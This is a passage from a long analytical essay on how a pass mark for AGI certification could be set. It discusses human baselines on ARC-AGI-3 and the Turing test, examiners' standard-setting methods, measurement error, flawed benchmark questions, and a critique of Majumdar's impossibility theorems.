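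ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public environments. These add up to 145 finished games out of 342, or 42%. All ten people who played one environment finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another, and in 15 of the 25 fewer than half did. ARC Prize deliberately made the public environments easier than the private ones on which it ranks AI systems. Some players may have given up. Across all the testing, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had up to half an hour, and the $5 reward gave them little reason to persist.

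For each level, ARC Prize also compares machines only with the people who completed it, using their median number of actions as the baseline. When OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "effectively reaching human parity", it was therefore comparing Astra with successful players. Astra's result in the more generous harness is better than the phrase suggests, because the median of everyone who tried would have been an easier target.

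An average player would not score 100%. ARC Prize gives more weight to later levels and caps a player's score for an environment at the weighted share of levels completed, so someone who completes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40%. Ten people played each of five public environments, and ARC Prize lists how far each person got. Under its caps, those fifty games average at most 67%, before any deduction for wasted moves. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness on harder environments, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Astra may well have outscored the average member of the public on that test, even though it fell short of ARC Prize's standard for AGI.

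A LessWrong user, momom2, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", which means manipulating statistics to get a desired result. That seems too harsh, because ARC Prize published the rule and much of the data, and a benchmark designer has a good reason to throw out puzzles that nobody can solve. The best AI systems did score below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, far worse than ordinary people by any reasonable measure. But momom2 is right that the rule guarantees a high human figure, so a certifier could not use that figure as a pass mark and call it typical human performance.

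### The people who lost the Turing test

Turing's imitation game is unusual because a person takes the test alongside the machine every time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people, some psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and the rest workers on the research platform Prolific. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

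When researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture and used slang, judges picked it over a real person as the human 73% of the time. Judges picked the real person in the other 27% of games, so the human participants would have failed a test with a pass mark of 50%.

The result also depended on who took part. Without the teenage persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 42% of games among the Prolific workers, which was not significantly worse than chance, and in 28% among the students, which was significantly worse. The same setup could therefore be said to pass with one group but not the other. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have had an advantage because they could ask each other about campus slang and places to eat lunch.

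People had trouble passing an easier version of the Turing test too. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the judge spoke to only one partner and had to say whether it was a person. Judges judged real people to be human only 67% of the time, and GPT-4 54% of the time.

These results are much better evidence about conversation than about general intelligence. In the 2025 study, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the better reasons for believing that a partner was human was that it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of humanlikeness. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, stresses that the conditions were narrow, with judges exchanging only a few minutes of text with a stranger. A sister or an old colleague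 would have far more evidence to judge by. The human players' failures are more useful to a certifier, because they show that a generally intelligent being can fail a test that many people associate with intelligence.

### The gatekeeping objection

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. A shopkeeper with a poor memory and no ear for music still has it. If a test of general intelligence fails her and ten of every eleven of her neighbours, it measures something else, perhaps the rarer quality of being better than average at everything. A certifier who uses that test to reject a machine as "not yet human-level" is saying something false, since the machine may be more capable all round than most humans.

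DeepMind's wording is open to this objection. Burnell and colleagues say a system lacks human generality if it lags behind people in even one faculty. If lagging means scoring below the median, and the rough calculation above is right, then about ten people in eleven lack human generality too, which cannot be what Burnell and colleagues meant.

The objection is also political, because whoever picks the comparison group and the percentile can decide the result in advance. An agency that disliked an applicant could require the 99th percentile in every faculty, while a friendlier agency could accept the 14th, and both could present their standard to the public as human-level. Forrester complains that critics keep raising the standard for AGI, which would be the same power exercised by people with no official position.

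Who gets hurt depends on what the certificate does. A small developer could lose customers to a large competitor that had helped to write the standard. If a contract promises a payment when AGI arrives, the side owed the money could wait forever. If the certificate triggers inspections, a pass mark set too high would hurt the public, because a company could truthfully say its very powerful system was not officially AGI. People who score poorly on mental tests, including many with disabilities, already struggle to be taken seriously, and they would hear from an official body that abilities like theirs fall short of general intelligence.

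One could defend the strict standard by saying that human generality belongs to humanity as a whole, and that nobody expects one person to have all of it. People make up for one another's weaknesses, and a machine sold as a replacement for a whole office might reasonably have to match the office's combined abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues ruled out this kind of aggregate. It may be a sensible standard for some purposes, but a certifier who adopted it should not tell the public that a machine that failed was below the level of an ordinary person.

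### Millions of copies

A better defence of a strict pass mark is that the same weakness is more dangerous in a machine than in a person, because a developer can run one model in millions of conversations at once. An accountant who gets a tax rule wrong harms her own clients, and a colleague may notice. When a model gets the rule wrong, every copy may make the same mistake, and having another copy check the work may not help much.

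Machines' failures are also harder to predict than people's. Because human abilities are correlated, an employer can infer a lot from a short interview. Someone who discusses contract law fluently can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, a combination hardly anyone would expect in a person.

Both points are true, but neither justifies the ten-median rule. Unpredictable weaknesses are a reason to test more abilities, each separately. A minimum mark in each faculty would catch the worst weaknesses, and it could be low enough for most people to pass. Copying is dangerous because the copies share the same errors. A tax program would be no safer for beating the median person at remembering faces, so this danger calls for a limit on how often a system makes serious mistakes in the work it will actually do.

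Copying also has nothing to do with whether a system is generally intelligent. If somebody could duplicate the shopkeeper a million times, her bad memory would cause a million problems, but each copy would be as intelligent as she is. The argument from copies is about whether to allow a system to be widely deployed. For a certificate that triggers inspections, it even supports a lower pass mark, because officials would want to inspect a system before its errors had spread to millions of users.

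### Testing for the job

American employment law has dealt with a similar dispute about tests that shut people out. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), black workers at a North Carolina power station challenged the company's entry rules for its better-paid departments. Duke Power had openly kept black employees in its labouring department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in the other departments. On the day in 1965 when the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination took effect, the company began requiring new recruits to those other departments to pass two general aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. It soon let existing workers without a diploma transfer if they passed both tests.

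The pass mark on each test was roughly the national median for people who had finished high school, which is close to the threshold in DeepMind's profile. If the two tests correlated at 0.5, only a third of high-school graduates would have passed both, by the same calculation as before. At the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of black men. White employees who had joined the better departments before the rules existed, without a diploma or test scores, continued to do their jobs satisfactorily.

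The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers. It held that an employer, whatever its intentions, could not use a requirement that disproportionately excluded black applicants unless the requirement was related to the job. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

The case has no legal bearing on AGI. The Civil Rights Act protects people from discrimination, and a model that fails an exam has suffered no injury under the Act. The workers also had to show that the rules disadvantaged one race more than others, and there is no equivalent for software. The consequences of a mistake are also different. Duke Power's tests kept out people who could do the work, whereas a safety regulator usually worries more about approving a system that can't do the work safely.

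The principle that a test should match the job is still a good one, but it is hard to apply to a certificate of general intelligence, which almost by definition measures the candidate in the abstract. A power station has specific jobs that a test can match, whereas a certifier would first have to decide what the certificate was for. If it is meant to settle a public claim that a machine is as capable as an ordinary person, most ordinary people should be able to pass the test. If it is for a contract about replacing office staff, the machine should be compared with office staff. A government that wants to inspect any system able to run a business unsupervised has no reason to wait until the system also beats the median adult at an unrelated skill, such as keeping a musical beat.

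## How is a pass mark set, and does the method work for machines?

A pass mark of 70% means nothing by itself, because an examiner can make any test easier or harder by changing the questions. Bodies that license nurses or electricians therefore set the pass mark by describing the weakest candidate who still deserves to pass, whom examiners call the barely competent candidate, and working out what that candidate would score on the test.

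### Three ways to find the number

The best-known procedure is named after William Angoff, an American testing expert who described it in 1971. In its usual modern form, the examining body recruits a panel of judges who know the work. The judges discuss the barely competent candidate until they can all picture one. Each judge then estimates, for every question on the test, what percentage of such candidates would answer correctly. Adding up a judge's estimates gives the score that judge expects a barely competent candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of these scores across the panel.

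Here is an invented example with three judges and a five-question test in first aid:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that someone is choking | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Cooling a burn | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Speed of chest compressions | 80% | 70% | 45% | 65% |
| Signs of shock | 70% | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| When to move an injured person | 65% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
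| **Expected score out of 5** | **4.0** | **3.5** | **2.7** | **3.4** |

The pass mark is 3.4 out of 5, or 68%. Scores are whole numbers, so a candidate needs four right answers to pass. Judge C's estimates alone would have let someone pass with three. Many panels then hold a second round, in which the judges see how real candidates did on each question, discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.

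In the bookmark method, which dates from the 1990s, judges don't have to estimate percentages. The examiners give the test to many candidates, then print the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads the booklet and places a bookmark where the barely competent candidate would no longer have a good chance, usually defined as two in three, of answering correctly. The pass mark is the score of someone who has exactly that chance on the bookmarked question. If the examiners defined a good chance as one in two, the same bookmarks would produce a lower pass mark.

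In the contrasting-groups method, the judges assess people instead of questions. Supervisors who know the candidates' work sort the candidates into competent and not competent, without seeing any test results. Everyone takes the test, and the examiners plot each group's scores as a curve. They usually put the pass mark where the two curves cross, but they can move it if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

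### How much judges disagree

In *Standard setting for clinical competence at graduation from medical school* (2006), Katharine Boursicot, Trudie Roberts and Godfrey Pell compared the pass marks that five British medical schools set using the Angoff method. Academics at each school were briefed on the method, then set pass marks for the same six practical exercises. The marks varied widely between schools, so a student could have qualified at one and failed at another with the same performance.

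A larger panel gives a steadier average. In the first-aid example, the three judges' totals have a standard deviation of about 0.66 marks. Dividing that by the square root of the number of judges gives the uncertainty in their average, which is 0.38 marks, or nearly 8 percentage points. With ten judges who disagreed to the same extent, it would be about 4 percentage points. But if everyone in the profession overestimates beginners, the average will still be too high, however large the panel.

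Judges do seem to find the estimates hard. In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998), James Impara and Barbara Plake had 26 teachers predict how their own students would do on a science test used throughout their school district. The teachers were not very accurate about their students as a whole, and they were less accurate about the borderline students, the group on which the Angoff method depends.

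### Nobody has met a barely general machine

Those teachers had met their borderline students, but a panel setting a pass mark for AGI would have to imagine the borderline candidate. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived several years ago, might picture an early chatbot, while Bach would have to picture something that doesn't exist yet. They might well compromise after a day of discussion, but the resulting number would reflect who argued better, since neither could draw on experience of such machines.

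A certifier could instead ask the judges to picture a person who only just counts as a well-educated adult. Judges have met plenty of such people, so they could probably produce a usable number. The certifier would then have to assume that a barely qualified person's score means the same thing when a machine gets it. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to doubt this. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire hardly affects people but could substantially change a language model's answers. And quick thinking often goes with high ability in people, whereas small language models tend to be faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Newer models may cope better with reordered questions, but the point about speed still applies, including to the speed tests that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

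The bookmark method has a different problem, because it needs one order of difficulty that holds for every candidate. GPT-5 could do calculus but not remember yesterday's conversation. In a booklet ordered from easiest to hardest for people, it would have failed some questions throughout, so no single bookmark could have separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

The contrasting-groups method needs a group of machines that everyone already accepts as general, and there isn't one. An examiner could use people as the competent group and today's AI systems as the group that isn't competent, but the test would then reward whatever distinguishes people from machines, such as making typing errors.

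Statisticians can also set thresholds without a panel. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes a procedure for language models in which the organisation deploying a model decides how much risk it will accept and converts this into a confidence level. A statistical model then finds the score at which a system's output is good enough at that level. In one example, at 80% confidence, three statistical models put the threshold at 0.54, 0.56 and 0.60, which is much closer agreement than many panels reach. But the procedure works only where someone has already labelled a set of outputs as right or wrong. A certifier has no set of machines labelled general or not general, so the procedure fails for the same reason as the contrasting-groups method.

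### Why a few questions can stand for the rest

A pharmacist's exams contain a few hundred questions, yet the public trusts her to answer thousands of others. This is reasonable partly because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In a typical set of such tests, one common factor accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people's scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in machines, using the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks.

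Machines' abilities appear far more uniform than people's, partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. But improvement over time makes any two benchmarks appear related, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies do because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%.

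Krakauer also found that the common factor was weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. He thinks this is because companies stopped simply building larger versions of the same design and began to specialise. However, each group contained only seven models. A figure of 64% for a later period is even less reliable, because it is based on four models and a different set of four benchmarks. Krakauer's statistical checks did not confirm a second common factor in any period they could cover.

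He also reports that once he removes the common factor, models that are strong on one benchmark tend to be weak on the others, and he interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. The average correlation among the remainders was −0.24, but arithmetic alone could explain that. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so each model's five remainders must sum to roughly zero. Five remainders of equal size that summed to exactly zero would have an average correlation of −0.25, even without any trade-off between abilities.

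The common factor is strong even at 77%, but a certifier would be wrong to conclude that a few good benchmarks could stand in for all the others. The five benchmarks are all written tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or code, and none requires a model to follow a tune or remember what happened last week. Krakauer's method could not have detected a memory problem that all the models shared, because if every model scores zero on a test, there are no differences to correlate. The common factor shows that a model that beats its rivals at one kind of written test will probably beat them at another, but not that any model is equally good at everything, which a certificate of general intelligence would imply.

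### Adding up GPT-5's marks

A compensatory rule lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, as when a school averages a pupil's marks. A conjunctive rule sets a separate minimum for each ability, as in a medical examination for pilots, where good hearing cannot make up for blindness. The choice of rule matters little for a candidate with similar scores in every ability, but it determines whether GPT-5 passes.

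GPT-5's total of 57% gives every ability the same weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the abilities aren't equally important. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything can't build on its experience. He would weight each ability by how closely it follows the common factor in people and how much other abilities depend on it, with the first providing 60–90% of the weight. The table below applies his one illustrative set of weights to GPT-5's 2025 profile.

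| Ability | GPT-5's share of full marks | Reynolds's weight | Resulting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90% | 13% | 11.7 |
| Reading and writing | 100% | 12% | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 100% | 13% | 13.0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70% | 14% | 9.8 |
| Working memory | 40% | 12% | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 7% | 0.0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 7% | 2.8 |
| Visual processing | 40% | 8% | 3.2 |
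| Auditory processing | 60% | 8% | 4.8 |
| Speed | 30% | 6% | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **57% with equal weights** | **100%** | **63.9** |

Reynolds's weights raise GPT-5's score by almost seven points, even though he criticised equal weights for being too lenient on systems with no memory. He gives memory storage a weight of only 7%, compared with 10% under the equal scheme, so a system that had no memory storage but was perfect at everything else would score 93% instead of 90%. The weight may be low partly because it is based on human data, and hardly anyone who takes a psychologist's test has a memory as empty as GPT-5's. Reynolds says that other researchers could defend different weights, and he wants evaluators to publish the totals under both schemes.

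A conjunctive rule, which sets a minimum for every ability, gives a clearer answer. With a minimum of 50%, GPT-5 would fail five of the ten abilities: both kinds of long-term memory, working memory, visual processing and speed. With a minimum of 30%, it would fail only memory storage, but that would still be enough to refuse the certificate. It scored zero there, so it would fail under any minimum above zero.

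Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They describe a system that scores 90% but has no memory storage as having a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the full profile beside the total. They require 100% for AGI, and at that score the choice of rule makes no difference. But a certifier who accepted 95%, to allow for a few bad questions or an unlucky day, would have to choose a rule.

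Some rules fall between the two extremes. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts with the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of their scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. The paper then averages over a family of means, from lenient to severe, and gets 24% for GPT-5, compared with the 58% it reports for the ordinary average. It notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% in two configurations. That is weak support, because two percentages from unrelated scales can be close by chance. A stronger argument for such a rule is that it penalises uneven abilities without letting one low score cause a fail, provided that score is above zero.

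### Does the ability last?

Reynolds also suggests testing whether a system keeps its abilities when conditions change, which is a better solution to the memory problem than his weights. He proposes three measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

To measure profile stability, the examiner tests all ten abilities, then repeats the tests under worse conditions, such as after a week's delay, without search tools or with reworded questions. The score is (1 + r)/2, where r is the average correlation between the old and new profiles, so 0.5 means the two profiles are uncorrelated. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a system whose marks all fell by half would still score 1. Reynolds therefore also reports how far the average dropped.

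To test durable learning, the examiner teaches the system new facts and procedures, checks that it has learned them, and tests it again after one, three and seven days. Each test takes place in a fresh session, without notes or tools. A system that scored 80% at first and 40% later would get 0.5, the later score divided by the first. The delay alone does not change a fixed model, so for most current systems the fresh session is probably a harder test than the wait.

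The last measure is error decay. The system attempts a difficult task several times, usually five, with minimal feedback. If its error rate falls from 80% to 20%, it has removed three-quarters of its errors and scores 0.75. It loses marks if its error rate rises from one attempt to the next.

Reynolds multiplies the three results and takes the cube root. A system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would get 0.54, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67. He then combines this overall stability figure with the weighted score to define three tiers of official attention:

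| Tier | Weighted score | Overall stability | Extra condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | None | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85 | Durable learning above 0.7 after three days | Independent audits, outside attempts to provoke failures, published results |
| C | Above 90% | Above 0.9 | All three measures above levels calibrated on people | Designation as general-purpose, with deployment restrictions and alignment tests |

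GPT-5's score of 63.9% is high enough for Tier A, but its stability is almost certainly too low. Reynolds gives no stability results for GPT-5, but its zero for memory storage suggests a durable-learning score close to zero. Even a system with perfect results on the other two measures needs more than 0.42 (0.75 cubed) for durable learning to reach Tier A.

Withholding the title of general intelligence from a system that forgets everything makes sense, but exempting it from monitoring is much harder to justify. A model with no memory between sessions could still help someone plan a cyberattack in an afternoon. Reynolds says regulators should replace his thresholds once they have data from many systems, but different numbers wouldn't solve this problem if even the lowest tier required durable learning.

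### How much can one score be trusted?

A candidate who takes the same kind of test twice rarely gets the same score. Psychologists call the typical size of this variation the standard error of measurement:

standard error = s × √(1 − r)

Here s is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates, and r is the test's reliability, roughly the correlation between scores from two sittings. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15. With a very high reliability of 0.97, the standard error is 15 × √0.03, or about 2.6 points. Psychologists usually allow about two standard errors either way, so they would report a score of 71 as a range from 66 to 76.

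The US Supreme Court considered this range in a death penalty case, *Hall v. Florida* (2014). The Court had banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002, but Florida's courts would not consider other evidence of disability, such as school records, unless a prisoner scored 70 or below on an IQ test. Freddie Lee Hall's lowest admissible score was 71. The Court struck down Florida's rule by five votes to four because the rule ignored measurement error. It held that a prisoner whose score falls within the margin of error must be able to present other evidence of disability.

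The ruling did not explain what to do with several scores, and in one case two reasonable methods give opposite answers. Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for a murder in 1997, took five IQ tests between 1979 and 2017. He scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, according to WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares ‘intellectually disabled’ murderer from execution*. If a court uses the lowest score and allows a three-point margin, his IQ could be 69. If it averages all five, it gets 74.6. Averaging also reduces the error to about 1.2 points if the five errors are independent, so the range is roughly 72 to 77, entirely above 70. That independence is doubtful, though, because all five tests were of the same man.

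Lower courts considered Smith's school records and behaviour as well as his scores and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama appealed, and the Supreme Court heard *Hamm v. Smith* but dismissed it on 21 May 2026 without settling the question, so the decision barring Smith's execution stands. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the methods for assessing multiple scores raised "complicated questions on which even experts may disagree" (Fritze, 2026, *Divided Supreme Court decision bars Alabama from executing an inmate*). Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the court had avoided its duty to provide workable rules.

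A certifier who ran the same model five times would face a similar choice between the best, worst and average result, and would need to announce it before the first run. *Hall* also suggests how to treat a borderline candidate. The certifier could issue the certificate if the whole range lay above the pass mark, refuse it if the whole range lay below, and otherwise run more tests.

For a test with right and wrong answers, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), if the questions are a random sample of those the examiner might have asked. A system that gets 80 out of 100 has a standard error of 4 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. Halving that interval would take 400 questions. Conjunctive rules, which require a system to pass every test, make the problem worse because the system could fail any one of them by chance. A system with a 95% chance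 of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all.

### When the marker is another machine

All this assumes that the marking is accurate. A test of general intelligence would include essays and long conversations, and a certifier might be tempted to have AI systems mark them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried this with essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, using a pass mark of 600 points. Of all the essays, 56% passed under the official marks but failed under the most severe of the inexpensive AI judges. After an adjustment based on 100 essays with known marks, that judge wrongly failed 10% of all the essays and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong, assuming the official marks were right.

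On a second collection of essays, AI judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% before any adjustment, while a trained human marker wrongly failed 4%. The adjustment can correct a judge that is too harsh overall, but not one that disagrees with people about which essays are good.

Researchers often don't report whether their markers agree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement that allowed for chance. The survey was not a random sample, so it doesn't establish how common the omission is. Caban proposes that any score used to approve a deployment should have a reliability of at least 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Scores can also depend on which model simulates the people an agent deals with. Caban cites an experiment with simulated shop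 customers in which agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. A candidate near the pass mark could pass or fail because of that choice.

### Faulty questions

A bad question can lower the highest score an honest candidate can reach. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one question in ten. A perfect candidate would score 90%, so if the pass mark were 90%, a candidate who made one mistake on the sound questions would fail.

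SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software, marks each repair by running automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. In practice the programmer could score higher, because a correct repair may happen to take the form that the tests expect.

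OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that had memorised the expected repair could pass a flawed test that a programmer who didn't know the repair would fail. With a pass mark of 90%, the certificate might go only to models trained on the answers.

FrontierMath had a similar problem with its advanced mathematics questions. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of the questions, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. Some errors were probably less serious, so the real ceiling would have been higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4.

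Faulty tasks can also award marks that weren't earned. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time, presumably because doing nothing was sometimes the right response or left the records as the marker expected. An examiner could mistake that score for modest ability. The certifier should therefore give the test to an idle program and a competent expert before setting a pass mark, and set it again whenever someone corrects the questions.

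## What can a finite test prove, about which system and for how long?

A test with sound questions and a reliable marker still covers only a tiny part of what people might ask a general system to do. What an examiner can infer about the rest depends on how many tasks the test contains and how the examiner chose them.

### A clean record

A system that attempts n tasks and fails none may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a value of p when that chance falls below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By that standard, the test rules out failure rates above about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

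| Tasks attempted without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Marcus and Brundage's proposed mathematics test requires a system to convert 20 papers without a failure. A system that passed could still fail on one paper in seven. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

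A system doesn't need such a low failure rate to be general, since people often fail too. The rate matters more for a limit on serious mistakes, which is needed to address the worry about millions of copies. A system that handled a million requests a day and failed at 1 in 1,000 would make a thousand mistakes a day.

The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent, and an examiner can easily overcount the independent ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments with at least six levels each, so a system that completed them all would have at least 150 successes. An examiner who counted each level as a task would put the failure rate below 2%. But the later levels of an environment build on the earlier ones, and a player who misunderstands the game will probably fail several in a row. If the examiner counted environments instead, the failure rate could be as high as 11%.

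Writing thousands of distinct tasks is hard. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize set up its own game studio and often found it harder to think of new environments than to program them. To check that two environments differed enough, its developers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the environments were probably too alike. Testing people for comparison adds to the cost. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so having ten people try each of 3,000 games would cost about $383,000.

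Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like those in the sample. A system that produced three thousand flawless spreadsheets could still be bad at comforting a grieving customer. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that a general intelligence should be able to do, so testers cannot sample from one as an opinion pollster samples from the electoral roll.

### Is certification impossible in principle?

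Majumdar argues that this problem has no complete solution. He defines AGI relative to four things: a set of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for computing, memory, time and tools. To qualify, an agent must meet nine conditions. It must be competent across most of the tasks, learn new ones quickly, benefit from earlier experience, combine its skills, and cope with small changes. It must pursue goals, use tools well, judge its own chances of success accurately, and obey constraints.

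His three main conclusions from this definition are that AGI exists only relative to a distribution of tasks, that a system can stop being AGI when the distribution changes slightly, and that no computer program can certify AGI without error. The first is sound, but the other two are much weaker than they appear.

The proof that AGI is relative to the task distribution takes one task that an agent does well and another that it does badly. The agent can qualify if the distribution contains only the first task, but fails if it contains only the second. The result of any examination depends on its tasks in this way, and the remedy is to publish the mix of tasks with the result. Majumdar is right that an announcement like Huang's, which names no tasks, is too vague to be true or false.

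Majumdar goes further and says that any sensible standard must name a distribution of tasks. One alternative is to require the agent to pass under every possible distribution. Majumdar proves that the hardest distribution for any agent consists entirely of its worst task, so the agent would have to pass every task separately. That requirement is clear, but no human could meet it.

#### Small changes

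To show that AGI is fragile, Majumdar replaces part of the test with a task that the agent always fails. If the standard allows an agent to fail 5% of tasks and the examiner replaces 6% of them with this task, the agent fails the test. The theorem requires the replaced share to be larger than the permitted failure rate, but Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes are enough. That is true only of an agent already at the limit.

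A system that passes by a wide enough margin will still pass if some of the tasks are replaced. When scores run from 0 to 100%, replacing 5% of the tasks can change the average by at most 5 percentage points. A system that averages 85% on a test with a pass mark of 80% will therefore still pass, however badly it does on the replacements. Similarly, if a test allows a system to fail 5% of tasks, one that fails 1% will still pass after any 4% of the tasks are replaced.

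His theorem on robustness to changes in the tasks themselves contains a similar slip. The robustness requirement allows scores to fall on a certain share of tasks, but he claims that an agent fails it if a change lowers the agent's score on any share above zero. The last step of his proof works only if the allowed share is zero.

The margin still leaves a real danger. Majumdar's measure of change, total variation distance, counts how many tasks are different but ignores how different they are. If an examiner slightly reworded every question, the whole test would count as changed, although a person might hardly notice. A system that depended on the original wording could fail badly, and the only way to find out is to reword the questions and test again. Large differences between the test and ordinary use are also a problem. If 30% of customers' requests are unlike anything in the test, an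 average score of 85% could fall to 55%.

#### Rare failures

Another of Majumdar's theorems concerns failures that the examiner never sees. Suppose an agent always fails one kind of task, which makes up a share ε of the distribution. The chance that none of n sampled tasks is of this kind is (1 − ε)^n, the same formula that gives the rule of three. If ε is 5%, a sample of 100 tasks will miss this kind of task only 0.6% of the time.

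No finite test can reliably distinguish an agent just inside the limit from one just outside it, because their results will look almost the same. Certifiers already know this problem as measurement error. Majumdar makes a stronger claim, that whatever the sample size, every method of deciding has some case in which it is wrong at least half the time. That does not follow from his calculation, which allows the examiner to become more accurate as the sample grows.

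#### A perfect certifier

Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to prove that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly (never approving a system that doesn't qualify) and completely (never refusing one that does). Rice's theorem states that no program can examine the code of every other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

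A program could run a long calculation and then behave like an AGI only if the calculation finishes. To decide whether to certify the program, the certifier would have to know whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can answer that question for every calculation.

Majumdar's own definition rules out this example, because every agent has a limited budget. If the calculation is still running when the time is up, the examiner can see that the agent has failed. Rice's theorem is about programs that might run forever, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that must stop. With a finite set of tasks and a time limit on each, a certifier could in principle run the agent on every task and count the failures.

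An infinite set of tasks is harder, because some exact questions about how time-limited programs behave on infinitely many inputs are undecidable. But if each task has its own probability, a finite number of tasks must account for 99.9% of the total probability, or any other share below 100%. A certifier who could calculate those probabilities and run those tasks would know the failure rate precisely enough to decide whether an agent passes, unless that rate exactly equals the pass mark.

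Exhaustive testing is still impractical. One picture in ARC-AGI-3 is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, so the number of possible pictures has 4,933 digits. A certifier has to rely on samples because there are too many possible inputs to test, regardless of Rice's theorem.

Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software, yet regulators certify the programs that control aircraft. They don't need a method that works on every program, because they examine one at a time, can require developers to write it in a form that is easy to check, and can refuse approval when they are unsure. In Majumdar's terms, they give up completeness. An AGI certifier would have a harder job because neural networks are much harder to inspect than flight-control software, not because of Rice's theorem.

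The same answer applies to Majumdar's conclusion that an AI system cannot certify itself or its successors. His theorem would rule out only a perfect judge of all agents, so a system could still gather good evidence about one successor by testing it. This does not settle whether anyone should trust a system's verdict on itself.

### The model or the whole system?

Majumdar's insistence on stating the budget is very practical, because GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark under different rules about what it could keep in memory.

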